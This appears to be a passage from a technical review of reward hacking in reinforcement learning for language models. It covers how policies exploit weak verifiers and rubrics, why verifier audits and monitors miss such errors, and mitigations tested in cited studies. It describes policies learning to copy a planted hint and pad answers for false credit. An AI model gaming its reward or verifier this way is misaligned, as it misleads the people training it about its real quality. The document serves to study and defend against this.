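An audit measures a verifier's performance on one policy's answers, but training changes the policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. That comparison was made outside reinforcement learning, but the rejection rate could fall in the same way if a policy's mistakes become subtler during training.

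A verifier's audit results can also get worse while the verifier stays equally good. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies verifiers that check only one of several requirements. In its GSM8K example, a solution succeeds if its answer is right and is in the required format, but the verifier checks only the format. The audit measures how often a successful solution outscores a failed one, counting ties as half.

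Before training, only 16% of the failed solutions had the right format, so a format check could recognise most failures. Training taught the policy the format, and 96% of the remaining failures were wrong answers in the right format. A format checker can only guess between these and the successes. With q as the share of failures that meet the requirement being checked,

audit score = (1 − q) × score against failures that break the requirement + q × score against failures that meet it

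A perfect format checker scores 1 on badly formatted failures and 0.5 on well-formatted ones, so its audit score is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures that are well formatted. This score falls from 0.92 to 0.52 as the policy improves. The actual checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it could still recognise badly formatted solutions almost perfectly.

Such an audit can even give the worse of two verifiers a higher score. Cieślak and Łubiński compared a perfect checker of one requirement in an engineering task with a learned checker that made some mistakes. The learned checker's output also contained a little information about the other requirement. Once 97% of failures met the first requirement, the learned checker scored 0.532 in the audit and the perfect one scored 0.515.

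Developers might react to a falling score by retraining the verifier on the policy's latest outputs. The researchers tested this on programs for processing heart signals, which had to stay within limits on time, memory and computation. They used two types of small classifier on the outputs of two language models. In all four combinations, the original classifier perfectly separated valid programs from invalid ones on the models' earlier outputs.

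Retraining on new outputs labelled by overall success lowered that score to 0.88–0.91 for neural networks and 0.52–0.57 for decision-tree models. Labelling the outputs by whether they met the resource limits helped, but one classifier still fell to 0.77 because the new outputs contained so few violations. Adding earlier outputs that included violations kept the score at 1.00 in all four combinations.

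These were small classifiers retrained once, so the size of the effect may differ for verifiers based on language models. The problem arises only when developers judge a partial check by overall success. They can avoid it by labelling the requirement directly, but they need examples that break the requirement. If 96% of failures meet it, a random sample of 100 failures contains only about four that don't.

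### An audit in order

An audit has to begin with judgments of correctness made independently of the verifier being tested. Suppose the verifier has accepted two answers, one right and one wrong. If their correctness had been swapped, every reward and policy update would have been the same. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use this argument in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* to prove that no monitor can identify accepted errors from the training record alone.

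1. Decide whether the reward should track correctness, resemblance or approval, and collect labels for that quality. This takes several hundred of the starting policy's answers, labelled by an exact checker or by people, with a second person labelling some of them. A panel of models is a weaker substitute. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that they were worth about two independent votes.

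2. Measure how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at each level of difficulty, then calculate the share of rewards that go to wrong answers. The labels from step 1 are enough if they include plenty of wrong answers to hard problems. Even if the verifier accepts none of 300 wrong answers, its false-positive rate could still be 1%. With a policy that is right 5% of the time, one reward in six would then go to a wrong answer.

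3. Test the verifier on answers that are wrong by design, such as empty text, unsupported claims of correctness and work that omits the difficult part. This requires a list of patterns and a few hundred problems (Lyu and colleagues used 471), but no new labels. The list should include faults that people found in earlier runs.

4. Count how often the starting policy produces each pattern on hard problems, and calculate exposure. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 answers, 16 for each of 250 problems, and a program that recognised the patterns. At 256 answers per step, a pattern that never appears in such a sample has an exposure of at most about 0.19. Any further fine-tuning makes a new count necessary, because patterns that made up only 1% to 2% of the examples were enough for exploitation.

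5. Measure selection error and, if the score has a fixed scale, optimism. The data are sets of answers to the same problem whose true order is known, including complete, partial, padded and wrong ones. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote six versions of an explanation for each of 60 cases.

6. Repair the worst faults and repeat steps 2 to 5. The new test needs patterns that played no part in the repair. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges retrained to reject known tricks still accepted newly found ones 9% to 31% of the time.

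7. Run a short pilot on the hard problems. The reward logs show how many groups receive identical scores and so teach the policy nothing. A new set of labelled answers from the end of the pilot shows whether true quality rose with the reward.

8. Keep the labelled failures, sorted by type, and repeat the audit as the policy changes. Each repeat needs newly labelled answers from the current policy as well as the stored failures. Report the two results separately, so that a change in the policy's mistakes doesn't look like a change in the verifier.

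## Detecting and limiting exploitation during training

Reward rises whether a policy is improving or exploiting its verifier, so a training run needs measurements that don't depend on the reward. Tests run beforehand can't replace these measurements, because they cover only the answers the policy wrote before training started. Each warning sign in the table can also have a cause other than exploitation, so none is enough reason on its own to stop a run.

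| What to log | Change that suggests exploitation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward and an independent judge's score on the same held-out prompts | Reward rises while the judge's score stays flat or falls | The judge is noisy or can't recognise the improvement |
| Average answer length and the share of answers that hit the limit | Steady growth or a sudden drop | The policy includes more useful content, or cuts padding |
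| Repetition within answers and across prompts | Looping text, or one phrase in most answers | The task calls for a fixed format |
| Diversity of answers to the same prompt | Answers converge on one topic or layout | The problem has one right answer and the policy has found it |
| The verifier's or discriminator's accuracy on the policy's latest answers | Accuracy falls | The policy's remaining errors are harder to spot |
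| A sample of newly rewarded answers, read by people | A growing share didn't deserve the reward | The sample is too small to show a trend |

A second learned verifier can serve as the independent judge. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a mathematics policy only on step scores from a reward model. That model gave the policy's solutions an average score of 0.51, but a second reward model gave them 0.03. For a policy trained with a safeguard, the two scores were 0.20 and 0.14, so the two models ranked the policies in opposite orders. The solutions that exploited the first model also overused certain stock words. However, both policies were right less than 2% of the time, so a better score from the second model didn't mean more correct answers.

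Output length is harder to interpret, because it can grow while the policy is still improving and shrink while the policy is exploiting its reward. In *RLAC*, a critic names one likely fault in each answer and an outside validator checks whether the fault is real. When Wu froze the critic, the policy's biographies became more accurate on average, partly because they contained fewer facts, but the number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8.

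On code, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real bug also fell, from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. A falling share could mean that the critic is missing more bugs or that a better policy leaves fewer to find. A repeat audit on stored and newly labelled errors can separate the two explanations. If the critic still catches the old errors but misses the new ones, the policy has moved to errors the critic can't recognise.

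The most informative answers to include in the sample that people review are those that earn a reward on prompts where the previous checkpoint earned none, because they show what training is teaching. A small sample can show that a problem exists but not that it is growing. If reviewers find 12 undeserved rewards among 100, the true share could be from about 7% to 20%, and a rise to 18 at the next check could be due to chance.

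### Weak and strong verifiers on the same rubrics

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked newly earned rewards on open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria, and a verifier's marks on those criteria determined the reward.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy was trained four times, with a weak and a strong verifier in each of two fields, medicine and science. A panel of three models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in each field.

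Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three judges reject / weight of all new credits

If an answer gains credit for criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and all three judges reject the one weighted 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

| Field | Weak verifier, start to end | Strong verifier, range |
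|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

Some of this is verifier noise, since a newly sampled answer can gain a credit by chance even if the policy hasn't changed. The upward trend under the weak verifier is stronger evidence of exploitation, and there was no such trend under the strong verifier. Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% under the weak verifier and rose by about 25 points, so the problem was not limited to a small policy.

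The damage also appeared on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The weakly verified policy's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The strongly verified policy reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. The weak verifier's reward was highest at or near the end of training, so choosing a checkpoint by reward would have missed the peak at step 200.

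The false credits came from three kinds of mistake. In 36% of the 53,447 cases, the verifier accepted an answer that met only part of a compound criterion. In 35% it treated an implied point as stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The strong verifier gave about a seventh as many false credits as the weak one, with almost the same proportions of each mistake.

### A correctly applied rubric can still reward worse answers

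To look for faults in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the strongly verified medical policy's final answers with the untrained model's. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

The trained policy's answers had nearly tripled in length. On a seven-point scale, the judges without a rubric rated it 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

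About 90% of the rubric weight was on inclusion criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a safety warning. Only 9% was on avoidance criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead.

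The HealthBench score rose during the same run, so it could not reveal this fault. HealthBench is also a rubric, and about three quarters of its weight rewards responses for what they include. An outside judge therefore has to be independent of the rubric as well as the verifier.

The size of the preference for the untrained model is less certain. The judges' instructions listed conciseness as a criterion and asked for special attention to false claims, which favours short answers. No people compared the two sets. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with a more balanced rubric, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. Each setting had only one training run.

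### What limited audits can correct

When the verifier is at fault, human checks can both expose the problem and provide correctness labels for changing the policy's updates. Moya and colleagues worked out how the labels can do this. They also proved that the training record can't reveal errors the verifier accepts.

Let G be the share of the policy's answers that are correct and H the share that are wrong but accepted. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the average reward is G + H, which doesn't depend on how the total divides between the two. In the simplest case, the policy can give one correct answer, one wrong answer that the verifier accepts and one that it rejects. Training by exact gradient steps then changes the balance at the rate

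change in log(H/G) = (1 − G − H)(H − G)

With G = 0.3 and H = 0.4, the rate is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. The wrong answer starts out more common, so its share of the accepted answers grows.

An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is really correct. From the errors that audits find, the method estimates which change to the policy's weights would raise H, then pushes the other way. Correct and incorrect answers depend on the same weights, so this push could lower G too. The method therefore removes the part of the push that would affect total acceptance:

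correction = −λ × (gradient of H − its component along the gradient of G + H)

λ sets the strength of the correction. The correction leaves G + H unchanged at that instant, so if it lowers H, it raises G by the same amount. If people audit only a quarter of the accepted answers, each error they find counts four times. The estimate is then right on average but noisier.

The guarantee requires a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct answer, exact gradients, and accurate audits that cover every policy error the verifier accepts. The correction must also remain stronger than the incentive to make these errors. Auditing only some of them can be enough if the audited and unaudited errors depend on the policy's weights in similar ways.

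Moya and colleagues tested the method on a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace six digits with six pairs of digits. The verifier checked only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

| Training | Correct answers (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.5 | 39.1 |
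| GRPO | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with audits of all accepted answers | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| GRPO with audits of a quarter of them | 95.2 | 4.4 |

The quarter-coverage runs used an average of 72 audits, compared with 293 for full coverage. A simpler version that pushed against audited errors without protecting acceptance did just as well by the end (98.4% correct with full audits) but improved more slowly at first.

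This was a favourable test because the exploit was already common and the audit labels were always right. If only 0.1% of accepted answers used an exploit, 72 random audits would have about a 7% chance of including at least one case. Audits of long proofs would also take far more work per label, and experts can miss the same errors that a grader misses.

### Interventions and their blind spots

Developers can change the reward as new faults appear, by co-training a discriminator or writing penalties during training. Alternatively, they can use an exact checker to limit the learned score's influence from the start. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) compared exact checkers with a reward model on 750 answers to hard-to-check mathematics problems. The exact checkers accepted at most 1.6% of the wrong answers, while the reward model accepted 18% to 46%, depending on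 its threshold.

Their method, HERO, uses the reward model only to rank answers within the accepted and rejected sets. Let s be an answer's reward-model score, rescaled from 0 for the lowest in its set to 1 for the highest:

reward for a rejected answer = −α + 2αs

reward for an accepted answer = 1 − β + 2βs

With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers earn rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted answers earn between 0.95 and 1.05. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained this way on problems with checkable answers averaged 62.0% on four benchmarks, compared with 58.3% when trained with the exact checker alone and 56.4% with the reward model alone. On two sets of problems with harder-to-check answers, judged by GPT-4o, it scored 66.3%, compared with 57.1% and 54.6%, respectively.

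The narrow bands protect less when every answer in a group fails the exact check. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the best-scored wrong answer gets the same advantage whether α is 0.05 or 1.

VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, restricts the use of the learned score further. It uses ordinary GRPO whenever at least one answer in the group passes the exact check, and uses a reward model's step scores only when all fail. In that case, it credits each step with the sum of its own score and those of later steps, then compares that total with the group average. As in ordinary GRPO, adding the same amount to every total has no effect, but a bias toward some solutions does.

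Restricting when the learned score was used mattered more than how credit was assigned to steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on the reward model's whole-solution scores averaged 10.0% on six benchmarks. Using those scores only when all answers failed raised the average to 26.7%, and VeriGate reached 27.8%. Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8%, and over two thirds of VeriGate's lead over GRPO came from one benchmark.

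RLAC suits tasks where a validator can check a specific claim but nobody can list everything worth checking. A critic proposes a fault in the policy's output, and the validator checks whether it is real. The policy earns 1 if the fault is not real and 0 if it is, while the critic is trained on the opposite outcome. With an 8-billion-parameter policy writing eight-sentence biographies, Wu reports a factual precision of 0.889 after 76,800 validator calls, compared with 0.867 after 438,949 calls when checking every fact.

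On code, RLAC averaged 56.6% with 97.5% fewer test runs than training on full test suites, which averaged 55.9%. Much of that reduction came from using 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000, though RLAC also ran roughly a quarter as many tests per problem. The validator has to be reliable. When Wu replaced its verdicts with random ones, the biographies written by a 4-billion-parameter policy became slightly less accurate than before training.

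Constraining the policy's updates doesn't require judging individual answers. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first train briefly on clean examples and find the main directions in which the weights change. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions.

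The test used a 3-billion-parameter mathematics policy with a planted loophole. Under ordinary training, true reward peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. Two methods that smooth the updates delayed the fall but also ended at zero. With one, five or ten allowed directions, true reward was still between 0.510 and 0.529 at the end of the second pass. The highest peak with this method was 0.541, less than 0.04 above what ordinary training would have achieved if stopped at its best checkpoint. This is a preliminary study of one model and one loophole. The method delayed exploitation in some settings but did not rule it out.

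Early stopping needs a measure that peaks when quality does. For rubric rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues derive one from the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the prompt, have the policy write answers, then measure how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with it

The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when shown the rubric. In all four runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's rubric score. This measure depends on the policy writing better answers when it can read the rubric, which the panel confirmed for both weak-verifier runs. In medicine, answers written with the rubric scored at least 0.75, while ordinary answers never exceeded 0.38.

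| Intervention | Main cost | Failure it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| HERO | Known answers, plus a reward-model score for every attempt | Persuasive wrong answers when every attempt fails |
| VeriGate | Known answers, plus step scores when every attempt fails | The same failure, and right answers reached by bad reasoning |
| RLAC | Training a critic and running a reliable validator | Faults the critic doesn't raise or the validator can't check |
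| Audit correction | Accurate labels throughout training | Rare exploits and errors the auditors miss |
| Limited update directions | Clean examples and a short supervised run | Exploits that the policy can learn through the allowed directions |
| Early stopping | Regular outside scores or, for rubrics, the probability gap | Faults learned before the peak, and anything the stopping measure omits |

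### From a warning to a decision

Suppose developers are training a policy to answer medical questions, using a rubric to assign rewards. Between steps 200 and 300, the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and the average answer grows from 400 tokens to 700, but an outside judge's score stays flat. The developers pause the run, keep the step-200 checkpoint and make these checks in order.

1. **Look for runaway answers.** They count answers that loop or hit the length limit. A sharp rise would point to repetition or a mismatched stop token, which they would fix before blaming the verifier. Both counts are below 1%, so they move on.

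2. **Test the outside judge.** The judge works without the rubric and compares old and new answers to 300 prompts, in both orders. The developers add pairs in which experts already know the better answer. If the judge failed on those, its flat score would mean little and they would need another judge. It passes, and it prefers the new answers 49% of the time, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Any real improvement is probably small.

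3. **Compare answers of similar length.** If the reward gain stayed at 0.10, length would be a side effect. It shrinks to 0.03, so most of the gain came with the extra text. That text could still be useful, so the developers don't add a length penalty yet.

4. **Apply the same rubric with a stronger verifier.** A gain of 0.10 would clear the training verifier and point to the rubric. No gain would point to verifier error alone. The stronger verifier finds a gain of 0.04, so about 0.06 of the original gain looks like false credit. The other 0.04 meets the rubric without making the answers better in the outside judge's view.

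5. **Have clinicians read the new credits.** They compare 60 newly rewarded answers with the old ones, without knowing which is which. If they clearly preferred the new answers, the outside judge would be the likelier problem and training could resume. Instead, they find that 22 answers lack content the verifier credited, and that 15 of the others contain the required facts but add false or irrelevant claims. These findings support both faults suggested by step 4.

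6. **Repair both faults and run a short trial.** The developers return to step 200, switch to the stronger verifier and give substantial weight to new criteria against false and irrelevant claims. They train for 50 steps, then repeat the blind comparison on new prompts. If the outside judge and the clinicians prefer the new answers, the run continues. If not, the developers keep the step-200 checkpoint.

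A length penalty alone would have shortened the answers, but the verifier would still have given credit for content the answers lacked, and the rubric would still have put little weight on false claims.
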